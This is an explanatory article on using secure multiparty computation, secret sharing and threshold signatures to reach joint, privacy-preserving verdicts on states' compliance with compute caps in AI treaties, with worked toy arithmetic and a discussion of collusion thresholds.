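# Secure multiparty computation for joint verdicts on AI treaty compliance

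## What it means to compute a treaty verdict jointly

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute an agreed function of their secret inputs while learning nothing except the result. Members of a treaty on artificial intelligence could use it to check one another's compliance. Each state would enter secret figures about its computing, and the states would jointly calculate a verdict, usually a single bit indicating whether the figures are within the treaty's limits. No state would see another's figures, and no outside machine would hold them in full.

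No treaty of this kind is in force as of 2026, and most activity so far is discussion. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to keep discussing AI safety and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools. Among the draft treaties, one by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part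 of it because the parties do not trust each other.

### What a treaty would limit

Most proposals start from compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) or, more roughly, in chip-hours. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that proposals focus on compute because chips are physical objects, which a treaty can control more easily than data or algorithms. The simplest rule is a cap on the total compute of a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses that rule as one of its worked examples, but acknowledges that the size of a run is only sometimes a proxy for the risk.

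A cap on declared runs achieves little if a state can train a model elsewhere without declaring it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into four checks: whether the state did the training or deployment it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the state has large clusters it did not declare. The paper considers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

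To check for side work on declared chips, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a log of what its chips did, the verifier confirms that the log is right, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 7 million went into permitted work, 200,000 remain unexplained, and if the smallest forbidden run needs 5 million, it did not happen there that month. But 25 such data centres could together supply the 5 million, so somebody has to sum the unexplained hours over every site and over time. A state would rather not give that sum to a rival, and the sum is easy to express as a function of secret inputs.

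A treaty could also forbid the release of untested models. Baker and colleagues list hypothetical rules that include regular tests of the most advanced models for risks to international security, and a halt to development or large-scale deployment while a model poses unmanageable risks. Reaching a verdict on a rule like that requires running the model on the tests, which takes far more computation than adding up chip-hours.

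### Why states hold the evidence back

Writers on verification borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state or company showing that it complies, and the verifier is the state or body checking it. When the states are rivals, each usually has to be both.

A prover often wants to hide the evidence that would show it is complying. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state has to open itself up to demonstrate compliance but believes that doing so makes it less secure. They cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks would mean collecting information on the civilian biotechnology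 industry, including trade secrets. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests, the only category that called for intrusive verification.

According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond the point at issue, and how much the other side has already learned from its satellites and spies. MPC is meant to reduce what the check reveals. Harack and colleagues write that a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might face no tradeoff at all. Human inspectors can't offer that, since they notice and remember things they did not come for. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) contrasts them with code, which both sides can read in advance to confirm that it transmits only what the job requires.

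AI evidence varies in how much damage a leak would do. Baker and colleagues rank declarations of how a state used its chips as highly sensitive, because they contain model weights, data and training code. They consider declarations of which chips a state owns less sensitive, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Totals of training compute probably fall between the two. A total does not let a rival copy a model, but it does show how much effort a state is putting into AI. It could also reveal that a state has much less computing power than its rivals believe, which the state may want to hide. Harack and colleagues mention protecting a bluff as a reason for secrecy in general.

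The verifier has secrets too. Harack gives the example of a test for whether a model can help build biological weapons, where the questions may contain dangerous knowledge. A prover who has seen the questions can also train a model to pass the test while defeating its purpose.

### States A and B and the neutral body N

Suppose A and B are rival states under a treaty that caps the compute each may use for training in a year. N is a neutral body, perhaps an international agency. A splits its secret total into three shares, each of which looks like a random number. It keeps one, sends one to B and sends one to N. Neither B nor N can learn anything about A's total from the share it holds. The three then do arithmetic on the shares and exchange messages to work out whether the total exceeds the cap, and they release one of two answers, "within the cap" or "over it". Afterwards they do the same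 for B's total.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing* (2026), a paper on testing systems without exposing them, informally defines such a protocol as one in which the parties learn the right result (correctness) and nothing else (privacy). In its example, one party holds a signal, the other holds a formal requirement, and together they compute how well the signal meets the requirement. The treaty case with a secret test has the same structure, with a model in place of the signal.

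Even if the computation reveals only the verdict, the parties can still learn from the verdict. If A passes, everyone learns that A's total is at or under the cap, which is the purpose of the exercise. But if B could repeat the question with a new cap of its choice each time, each answer would halve the range in which A's total could lie. Thirty answers would narrow it to about a billionth of the original range, without anyone breaking the cryptography. So the treaty has to fix the question, and how often anyone may ask it, before any party sends out shares.

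MPC defines three roles, which don't correspond to prover and verifier. An input party supplies secret figures, a computing party holds shares and runs the protocol, and a recipient learns the verdict. Here A and B have all three roles, while N computes and receives the verdict but has no figures of its own. A cloud company in A might only supply figures from its data centres, and another treaty member, C, might only receive the verdict. The distinction matters because a treaty could have hundreds of input parties but only three computing parties, and the guarantee of secrecy depends on those three.

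What kind of misbehaviour the three must withstand is a separate choice. A semi-honest party follows the protocol to the letter but keeps every message it receives and tries to work out the secrets from them. A malicious party may also send false messages, whether to learn more or to change the verdict. If B is semi-honest, A has to worry about its total leaking; if B is malicious, A also has to worry about B turning "within the cap" into "over it". Parties may conspire as well, and the collusion threshold is the largest number of computing parties that can pool what they hold without breaking the guarantee. (None of this stops A from splitting up a false total in the first place. A protocol can compute perfectly on a lie.)

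Designs for AI verification also draw on other tools, which readers can easily confuse with MPC.

A commitment is a short string, usually a hash of some data, that fixes the data without revealing it. If A publishes a commitment to its compute log in January and opens the log in June, anyone can recompute the string and check whether A has altered an entry. Harack and colleagues note that a verifier can gain confidence in a large set of committed records by picking a small selection for the prover to open.

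Confidential computing means running code in a protected area of a chip that keeps the data secret and signs a statement of what ran. A and B could both read the program, then send encrypted data to such a chip and receive only the program's output. They would then have to trust the chip and its maker. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on current versions to withstand a determined attack by a state such as the United States or China.

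A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A could prove to B that the total in its committed log is under the cap, and B would not need to hold a secret share of the data. The prover produces the proof alone and knows all the data, so the technique is better suited to calculations on one state's secrets than to those that combine the secrets of several states.

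### Who has proposed it

Researchers have mentioned MPC in connection with AI governance for some time. GovAI's *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases* only lists it as one of several tools for input privacy, which means processing information without gaining readable access to it. Another tool on the list is homomorphic encryption (calculating on data while it stays encrypted). Most of the main studies of treaty verification cover MPC in even less detail, and the rest go little further.

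The cryptography section of Harack and colleagues' survey covers encryption, signatures and commitments, but not MPC. In their central scheme, the prover's data centre produces commitments to its work. The prover later reveals the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected, where the compliance tests run using confidential computing. Two footnotes describe ideas close to the arrangement with A, B and N. In one, they suggest that the prover, the verifier and a credible third party each supply a device to make the same commitments, so that any mismatch raises an alarm. In the other, they discuss equipment that encrypts everything leaving a data centre under keys from both sides, and suggest adding keys that neutral parties control. Both ideas spread trust over three parties, but neither has the three compute on data that stays split between them.

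Baker and colleagues use the term "multi-party computation" differently, in a footnote, for a function of confidential computing in which several parties give encrypted data to one program on specific hardware. That hardware works on the secrets in one place, so an attacker who breaks it gets everything. Splitting a secret into shares is meant to avoid this. None of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification uses secret sharing. Three use features of chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

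In their executive summary, Scher and Thiergart also propose using hardware, by re-running part of the declared work in a mutually trusted data centre and testing models under confidential computing. They call the trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The newest of the large studies is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of American, Chinese and other authors. Its abstract divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and names no particular cryptographic method. MPC could plausibly count as either proof-based or infrastructure-based.

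Some designs pursue the aims of MPC by other means. In *If you can't trust then verify*, a single auditing computer inside a secure environment examines a sample of an AI system's traffic and releases only a signed message that an exchange complied with the treaty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which the only components both sides must trust are some analog parts that both can inspect. It relies on repeating the computation, cross-checking the results, and physically monitoring the area around the equipment. MIRI's related *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative fallback for when they mature.

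No known published design for an AI treaty specifies MPC in enough detail to say who holds the shares, how many holders may collude and which protocol they run. The most likely reason is computational overhead. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call cryptographic methods that don't use special hardware, such as zero-knowledge proofs, "egregiously expensive" for AI. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says that proving which model produced an output causes a slowdown of several orders of magnitude. Yonadav Shavit, whose 2023 scheme inspired much of Harack and colleagues' report, had earlier found zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale and proposed a neutral cluster that prover and verifier both trust, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

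These complaints concern one family of methods applied to the most demanding task, tracing an AI model's calculations. They don't establish how demanding it would be for three parties to add up a few thousand secret totals and compare the sum with a cap.

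## Theory: how secret-shared figures become a yes or no

This example again uses states A and B and the neutral body N, but the treaty now caps the two states' combined training compute at 60 units a year. A has used 20 units and B has used 35, so the right answer is "within the cap". The parties can reach it by arithmetic on small whole numbers, and readers can check every step below by hand.

### Sharing and adding

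All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means the parties divide each result by 101 and keep only the remainder. So 135 becomes 34, and −46 becomes 55.

To split its figure, A picks a random number, here 7, and forms the line 20 + 7x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and the shares are its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. B does the same with the line 35 + 50x. Each state keeps one share of its own figure and sends out the other two.

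| Party | Share of A's 20 | Share of B's 35 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (x = 1) | 27 | 85 | 11 |
| B (x = 2) | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| N (x = 3) | 41 | 84 | 24 |

Each party adds the two shares it holds, without sending any messages. The three sums lie on a new line, 55 + 57x, whose value at x = 0 is the total. Two points fix a line, so any two parties could combine their sums to recover the total. A and B would calculate 2 × 11 − 68 = −46, which is 55 modulo 101. B and N would calculate 3 × 68 − 2 × 24 = 156, which is also 55 modulo 101.

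The method comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). It splits a secret into n pieces so that any k of them restore it and k − 1 reveal nothing. A straight line gives k = 2, and higher values of k need a curve of higher degree. Shamir starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each carries one number no longer than the secret.

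Why does one share reveal nothing? B holds 34 as its share of A's figure. If A's figure were 60, a slope of 88 would produce that share, since 60 + 2 × 88 = 236, which is 34 modulo 101. If the figure were 0, the slope would be 17. Each of the 101 possible figures goes with exactly one slope, and A chose the slope at random, so B is left exactly where it started. No future computer or algorithm can change this, because there is nothing in the 34 to extract. (The guarantee covers the shares themselves. If the states send them over an encrypted line, an eavesdropper who breaks the encryption can collect enough of them to restore the figure.)

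The modulus has to be larger than any total that could occur. If the two states had used 70 and 60 units, their total of 130 would come out as 29 and pass. A state could also enter 91, which is the same as −10 modulo 101 and would shrink the total by 10. The parties can prevent both problems by using a much larger prime and checking that each input lies in a sensible range (here, say, 0 to 50). They can run that check on the shares, using the comparison described below.

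Treaty bodies might hold shares of running totals for months, so a spy could steal one from N in March and another from B in September. Shamir's solution is to change the line but keep the secret. The parties jointly add a random line that passes through zero, such as 9x, which changes the sums from 11, 68 and 24 to 20, 86 and 51. Any two of the new shares still give 55, but A's old share and B's new one would give 37.

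### Multiplying

A treaty formula will usually need products as well. Chip-hours are chips times hours, and the comparison with the cap consists mostly of products of hidden bits. Addition and multiplication are enough to compute any function because they can express all logic on bits, as Kalai (2025) explains in *Lecture 24*. For two bits a and b, "both are 1" is ab, and "exactly one is 1" is a + b − 2ab.

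The product of 20 and 35, the numbers in the table, is 700, or 94 modulo 101. Each party can multiply its own two shares, which gives 73, 45 and 10, and these lie on a curve whose height at zero is 94. But the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Multiplying two parabolas gives a curve that takes five points, and three parties have only three. The product's coefficients are also no longer fully random, so opening the product could leak something about the two factors.

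Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, showed how the parties can bring the curve back down to a random line without seeing it. They add random curves that are zero at x = 0 and then cut off the higher terms. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* gives a shorter version. For any parabola, the height at zero is three times the first height, minus three times the second, plus the third (here 219 − 135 + 10 = 94). So each party treats its product as a fresh secret and splits it along a new random line:

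- A splits 73 along 73 + 5x, which gives 78, 83 and 88.
- B splits 45 along 45 + 20x, which gives 65, 85 and 4.
- N splits 10 along 10 + 40x, which gives 50, 90 and 29.

Each party now holds one number from each row. It multiplies its three numbers by 3, −3 and 1 respectively and adds the results. A gets 89, B gets 84 and N gets 79. These lie on the line 94 − 5x, so after one round of messages the parties again hold ordinary shares, this time of 94.

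With many multiplications in a row, the rounds add up. Beaver (1992), in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*, moved most of the work to a time before the secret figures exist. In advance, the parties create shares of two random numbers and of their product, say 6, 9 and 54, which none of them knows. When the real figures arrive, they open only the differences 20 − 6 = 14 and 35 − 9 = 26. The product they want is

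14 × 26 + 14 × 9 + 26 × 6 + 54 = 700.

Since 14 and 26 are now public, each party can work out its share of this sum alone. The differences reveal nothing, because the 6 and the 9 were random. But the parties have to discard each "triple" after one use. If A's next figure were 23 and they masked it with the same 6, everyone would see that it had gone up by 3. This method suits a treaty because the parties could prepare triples in the weeks before a reporting date, leaving only short exchanges for the day itself.

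### Comparing the total with the cap

The parties now hold 11, 68 and 24 as shares of the total and want to know whether the total is at most 60. Comparing each share with 60 doesn't help, because a different random slope would have produced different shares of the same total.

Nishide and Ohta's *Multiparty Computation for Interval, Equality, and Comparison without Bit-Decomposition Protocol* uses a random mask. The parties first create a number r between 0 and 100 that nobody knows. They hold shares of r itself and separate shares of each of its seven binary digits. Then they add r to the total and reveal the result. If r is 30, everyone sees 85, but 85 was just as likely with any other total, because r could equally well have been any number from 0 to 100.

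The public 85 turns the question about the total into a question about r. The total is 85 − r, so it lies between 0 and 60 exactly when r is greater than 24 and less than 86. (If r had been 90, the masked total would have wrapped round to 44, and a breach would have meant an r between 45 and 84. The parties can tell from the public number which case they are in.)

The parties have r in binary digits, so they can compare it with 24 in the usual way: find the first digit from the left where the two numbers differ, and the number with a 1 there is the larger. In binary, 30 is 0011110 and 24 is 0011000. On shares, the steps are these:

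1. Mark every position where the digits differ: 0000110.
2. Turn everything after the first 1 into a 1: 0000111. This step takes most of the multiplications.
3. Subtract from each digit the one to its left, so that only the first difference remains: 0000100.
4. Multiply by the digits of r and add up. The result is 1, so r is greater than 24.

These strings exist only as shares, so nobody learns even which digit decided the comparison. The parties test r against 86 in the same way, multiply the two hidden results and open the product. The product is 1, which means "within the cap". Apart from that bit, they have opened only numbers already made meaningless by a random mask.

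The parties must generate the digits of r without anyone learning them. Each party shares a random number, and the sum of these is a hidden number s. The parties compute s² on shares and open it. Suppose it is 25. Modulo 101, 25 has two square roots, 5 and 96, and nobody knows which of them s is. Dividing s by 5 gives a hidden 1 or −1, and adding one and then halving turns this into a hidden 1 or 0. Seven such bits make a number from 0 to 127, so the parties check on shares whether it is below 101 and start again if it is not.

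Nishide and Ohta count 13 rounds for this kind of test and about 110 multiplications per bit of the modulus. That comes to 771 multiplications in the toy example and about 7,000 for a 64-bit modulus. Adding up the shares requires no messages, whether they come from two states or a thousand data centres. The range checks and the final comparison therefore account for nearly all the communication in a compute-cap check, apart from handing out the shares.

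Cryptographers have worked on that comparison for twenty years. In *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) list a 2006 protocol that needs 44 rounds, a 2009 protocol that needs 5 and their own, which needs 2. The protocols rest on different assumptions, and the counts exclude preparation, which they write can take dozens of times the resources of the comparison itself. Their design leaves preparation to a "dealer", an outside party that creates the masks, distributes them as shares and then leaves. A neutral agency could be the dealer without ever seeing a figure. It would still need watching, because if it told B that r was 30, B could subtract 30 from 85, get 55 and work out A's 20.

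*Improved Primitives for MPC over Mixed Arithmetic-Binary Circuits*, by Escudero, Ghosh and colleagues, showed how to make the masks more efficiently without a dealer. In its "edaBits", the parties share r modulo a large number but share its binary digits modulo 2, where logic operations take less work. This cut the communication for a comparison by a factor of 2 to 60. *SoK* (2025), a survey of MPC protocols, presents edaBits as a tool for settings where the parties can't safely convert their shares from numbers to bits on their own. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) describes a more roundabout method for a monitoring system, in which the parties convert both numbers fully into hidden bits and compare them from the top digit down. The number of rounds then grows slowly with the number of digits.

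### Two states without a third party

If A and B can't agree on an N, they can use a garbled circuit, a two-party method that goes back to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. A writes the question "is the sum at most 60?" as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. For every wire, A picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. For every gate, A makes a table with four rows, one for each combination of inputs. Each row contains the correct output string, encrypted under the two matching input strings. A shuffles the rows of each table and sends the tables to B.

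With one string for each input wire, B can decrypt exactly one row of each table. That row contains the string for the next wire, so B can work through the circuit without knowing which strings stand for 0 and which for 1. A reveals what the strings stand for only for the last wire.

A can send the strings that encode its own 20. B needs the strings for its 35, but it can't tell A which ones. A can't send both strings for a wire either, because B could then try out other inputs. They solve this with "oblivious transfer". For each digit, B sends A two public keys but holds the private key to only one. B puts that key first if its digit is 0 and second if it is 1. A encrypts the string for 0 under the first key and the string for 1 under the second. B can read only the string it needs, and A can't tell which one that was.

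The number of rounds stays the same however large the circuit is, which suits parties on different continents. But the basic version assumes that A is semi-honest. A malicious A could garble a different circuit, perhaps one that outputs a digit of B's figure, and B couldn't tell because it would see only random strings. Some protocols catch this, but they need more computation and communication. In versions for three or more parties, the parties garble the circuit jointly so that none of them knows what the strings mean.

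### Signing the verdict

Other members of the treaty, such as C, took no part in the computation and need proof of its result. A digital signature on a message like "2027, combined cap, within" would do, but anyone who held the signing key could forge verdicts. The parties therefore secret-share the key too.

Shamir described a similar case, in which a company's cheques need approval from three executives. Each executive inserts a card holding a share of the key into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque, and destroys the key. The whole key exists briefly in one machine, and rival states would have to agree on who builds that machine. With a threshold signature, the parties sign using their shares and never rebuild the key.

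Signing with a shared key is simplest when the signature only requires adding the key to other numbers and multiplying it by a public number, as in the Schnorr signature. The main part of that signature is z = k + e × s, where s is the secret key, k is a random number used only once, and e is a hash that anyone can compute from the message and some public values. The parties create s and k as they created the mask, by each sharing a random number and adding up the shares. Suppose the key is 42, on the line 42 + 13x (shares 55, 68 and 81), the one-time number is 10, on the line 10 + 30x (shares 40, 70 and 100), and the hash is 5. Each party computes its own share of z modulo 101, and they get 12, 6 and 0. Any two of these shares restore 18, which is 10 + 5 × 42 modulo 101. C checks the result against a public key, as with any other signature, and nobody ever sees the secret key. Real keys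 are about 77 decimal digits long, and real protocols add safeguards against a signer who cheats.

Any two of the three could also sign a false verdict, so the required number of signers is as much a political choice as the collusion threshold.

A large quantum computer could forge Schnorr signatures, and a treaty record may have to convince people decades from now. ML-DSA, a US signature standard meant to resist quantum computers, is harder to split among several parties. The signer has to check that certain numbers derived from the secret key are small enough, and try again if they aren't. When the key is secret-shared, this check requires another hidden comparison. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes a threshold version that combines Shamir sharing with edaBits. ML-DSA's modulus is 8,380,417, slightly less than 2²³, so the parties discard any mask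 that is too large and draw another, as in the example with 101 and 128.

### What the verdict gives away

Ben-Or and colleagues call a protocol private if a coalition learns nothing beyond what it could work out from its own inputs and outputs. A protocol can meet this definition and still let one party discover another's secret. If A and B publish their total of 55, A can subtract its own 20 to get B's figure of 35. With ten states in the total, A would learn only the sum of the other nine, but any nine together could still work out the tenth's figure.

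A yes or no reveals less, though how much depends on what the recipient already knows. The treaty caps the combined total at 60 units and A used 20, so A learns from "within the cap" that B used at most 40. If A had used 50, it would have learned that B used at most 10. A can exploit this by lying. If it enters 50 instead of 20, the answer shows whether B used at most 10. Here the answer would be "over", and A might then claim a clerical error and ask for a second run. The parties should therefore commit to their figures beforehand and not allow reruns on request.

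If A can move the cap openly, it can halve the range with each question, as in any binary search, and needs only six. It knows its own 20 and knows that B's figure lies between 0 and 50:

| Cap A asks about | Answer | B's figure must lie in |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | over | 26–50 |
| 57 | within | 26–37 |
| 51 | over | 32–37 |
| 54 | over | 35–37 |
| 56 | within | 35–36 |
| 55 | within | 35 |

A treaty that fixes the cap and allows one question a year prevents this, but a breach in February goes undetected until December. Asking more often doesn't always reveal more. Suppose the parties compare the year's running total with the same cap of 60 every month. Running totals never fall, so a "within" in December implies a "within" in each of the eleven earlier months, and compliant states reveal nothing extra. If they break the cap, the answers also reveal in which month. Separate monthly caps would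 reveal more even about compliant states, since each month's question would concern a new figure.

The parties can also add noise, a hidden random number, to the total before the comparison. Suppose the noise is a whole number from −5 to 5, each equally likely. A total of 55 still always passes, but a total of 58, which is within the cap, fails 3 times in 11, and a total of 63, which is over it, passes 3 times in 11. States are unlikely to accept a test that can randomly label them violators when they have complied. They could agree to count only noisy totals above 65 as a breach, which would clear every compliant pair, but then a total as high as 70, a sixth over the cap, could pass.

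Even with noise, the parties still need a limit on questions. If they draw new noise for each question, A can repeat the same question and work out the total from how often the answer is yes. If they draw noise once for each figure and keep it in shares, the binary search ends at the total plus the noise, and A still learns B's figure to within five units.

Differential privacy, the formal theory of such noise, sets the amount of noise by how much one participant could change the result. With two states, one participant can account for most of the total, and noise large enough to hide that would make the verdict unreliable. The method works better when hundreds of data centres report, because noise that hides one site can be small relative to the sum. That noise would not hide what a whole state is doing. Fixing the question and asking it only occasionally protects that information better,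 without reducing accuracy.

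## Theory: how many colluding states a protocol can survive

B holds 34 as its share of A's figure, and N holds 41. Either share alone reveals nothing about A's figure, but B and N can combine them to compute 3 × 34 − 2 × 41 = 20, A's secret figure. So when three parties share secrets along straight lines, the collusion threshold is one. Using more parties and curves of higher degree raises the threshold, up to limits that cryptographers worked out between 1987 and 1989.

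### Parties that only leak

In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, and independently Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, showed that n parties can compute any function with perfect secrecy if all of them follow the protocol and fewer than n/2 pool what they see. Perfect secrecy holds however much computing power the colluding parties have. Asharov and Lindell (2011) wrote out the complete proof for the Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (BGW) protocol in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*.

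The limit of one half comes from multiplication, which the comparison with the cap requires. To keep t conspirators from learning the secret, the shares must lie on a curve of degree t, which takes t + 1 points to determine. Multiplying two such curves gives one of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 points. Each party supplies one point, so there must be at least 2t + 1 parties. Addition has no such limit. A could split its figure into n random numbers that add up to it, and n − 1 conspirators would learn nothing from their pieces.

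No better way of multiplying avoids this. To prove it, suppose A and B are the only states, each has used either 0 or 1 units, and the cap is 1. The total breaks the cap only if both used 1. If A used 0, the verdict is "within" whatever B used, so the messages must not reveal B's figure to A. B chooses its messages using only its own figure, some random numbers and what A has sent so far. Therefore, in any conversation that could occur when A used 0, B's messages must be exactly as likely whether B used 0 or 1. The same is true of A's messages in any conversation that could occur when B used 0.

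Any conversation that could occur when A and B both have 0 is just as likely if B's figure changes to 1, and still just as likely if A's figure then changes to 1 too. So the same messages appear equally often when the total is 0 and when it is 2, and nobody can read the right verdict from them in both cases.

The argument extends to larger groups. If a four-party protocol could keep secrets from every pair, A could play two of the parties and B the other two, which would give them the kind of two-party protocol already ruled out.

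The theorem also assumes private channels, which no outsider can read. An ordinary encrypted link doesn't qualify, because its encryption could be broken. States could meet the requirement with couriers carrying one-time pads, which are lists of random numbers that the sender adds to a message and the recipient subtracts. The pads can be short because the protocol sends little data. A comparison with a 64-bit modulus takes about 7,000 multiplications, and in each one a party sends every other party one 8-byte number. That is about 56 kilobytes per link, so one memory card could hold pads for hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

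### Parties that lie

Suppose A, B and N open the combined total, of which they hold the shares 11, 68 and 24, and N announces 25 instead of 24. The shares of A and B give a total of 55, those of B and N give 53, and those of A and N give 4. Everyone can see that somebody lied, but A cannot tell whether it was B or N.

If there were a fourth party, D, its share of the same total would be 81. The points of A, B and D would lie on one line, and no other line would pass through three of the four points, so the parties could identify N's number as the wrong one and discard it.

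This is the smallest case of the 1988 theorem for malicious parties, which allows fewer than n/3 of them. If t parties lie or stop responding, the remaining n − t must still be able to reconstruct a product. That takes 2t + 1 points, so n must be at least 3t + 1. Under this bound, three parties such as A, B and N can't tolerate even one liar.

An input party can also cheat at the start by sending out shares that lie on no line at all, so that the result depends on which shares the parties happen to use. The remedy is verifiable secret sharing. Cramer, Damgård and Maurer (2000), in *General Secure Multi-party Computation from any Linear Secret-Sharing Scheme*, define it as a guarantee that even a dishonest dealer fixes one value, which the honest parties can later restore without the cheaters' help. One way to do it is for A to draw a surface instead of a line, such as 20 + 7x + 7y + 3xy,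 and give each party a slice:

| Party | Slice | Height at y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A (x = 1) | 27 + 10y | 27 |
| B (x = 2) | 34 + 13y | 34 |
| N (x = 3) | 41 + 16y | 41 |
| D (x = 4) | 48 + 19y | 48 |

The heights at y = 0 are the ordinary shares. Any two slices also have a number in common. For example, B's slice at y = 3 and N's slice at y = 2 both have height 73. B and N can compare these heights without learning anything new, and complain if they differ. With four parties and at most one liar, such complaints are enough to stop A from handing out inconsistent shares.

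In 1989 Tal Rabin and Ben-Or raised the limit for malicious parties to fewer than n/2. Their protocol needs a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone sees the same message. Without it, N can tell A one thing and B another, and A can't work out whether N lied or B misreported what N said. The protocol also has a tiny chance of producing a wrong result.

The extra strength comes from tags that make false shares detectable. In simplified form, A sends N the share 41 with a tag, and gives B two secret numbers for checking it, say 6 and 10. The tag is 41 × 6 + 10 = 256, or 54 modulo 101. If N later claims its share was 42, it needs a tag of 60. To find that tag it would have to guess the 6, with a one in 101 chance of being right. With a 64-bit modulus, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion. Honest parties can therefore discard false shares individually and don't need a large majority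 of true shares to correct for them.

These concessions matter little for a treaty. States can publish signed messages where everyone can see them, and the protocol's error rate is far below that of any inspection regime.

### Secrecy that rests on hard problems

The proof that two parties can't compute a verdict privately on their own assumes that A can extract anything B's messages contain, however much computation that takes. If A is limited to real computers, B can send its figure in a form that A can't decode. One way to do this is oblivious transfer, the technique with two public keys that garbled circuits use. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Wigderson used it to build a protocol for any number of parties.

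In their approach, each secret bit becomes n random bits that add up to it modulo 2, so restoring it takes all n. Multiplying is the hard part. Say A holds the pieces a₁ and b₁ and B holds a₂ and b₂. The product of the two hidden bits is

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁.

A can calculate a₁b₁ alone, and B can calculate a₂b₂ alone. For a₁b₂, A picks a random bit r and uses oblivious transfer to offer B two values, r and r + a₁. B takes r if b₂ is 0 and r + a₁ if b₂ is 1. B now has r + a₁b₂ and A keeps r, so each has a piece of the product and neither has learned the other's bit. They treat a₂b₁ the same way. To stop parties from lying, the protocol requires each one to commit to its inputs and attach to every message a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rules.

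A's figure then stays secret even if all the other parties work for B. Rival states should find that attractive, because A needs to trust only itself. But since every piece is necessary, any party can block the result by refusing to continue. Secrecy also lasts only as long as the underlying mathematical problem stays hard to solve, and B can store the messages and try again to break them in twenty years.

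The table gives the largest number of corrupt parties that each kind of protocol can withstand.

| Parties | Leaking only, private channels | Lying, no errors | Lying, with broadcast and a tiny error | Secrecy only, under hardness assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Garbled circuits, oblivious transfer, the usual threshold signatures and every general protocol that survives a corrupt majority rely on unproven assumptions. The efficient versions that Cramer and colleagues describe assume that nobody can break RSA or compute discrete logarithms. A large quantum computer could do both, so designers have been moving to problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial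 Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones against the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that unstructured lattices are no weaker than before. The attack becomes more competitive with older ones as the "degree", the size of each structured block, grows. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024. Some well-known methods of preparing multiplication triples against a corrupt majority use structured lattices with degrees of 8,192 or more, so the reassurance about the standards doesn't automatically cover them. On 5 December a joint statement from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed separate weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. It named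 no algorithms and said that the post-quantum standards are unaffected. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, in a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). If he is right, oblivious transfer and signatures built on those systems need replacing now, and a rival may already have stored shares sent over such links to decrypt later. None of this affects the theorems of 1988 and 1989, because a share on a random line contains nothing to decode. The 1987 theorem also still holds, because it guarantees security if suitable hard problems exist, and an attack only rules out one candidate.

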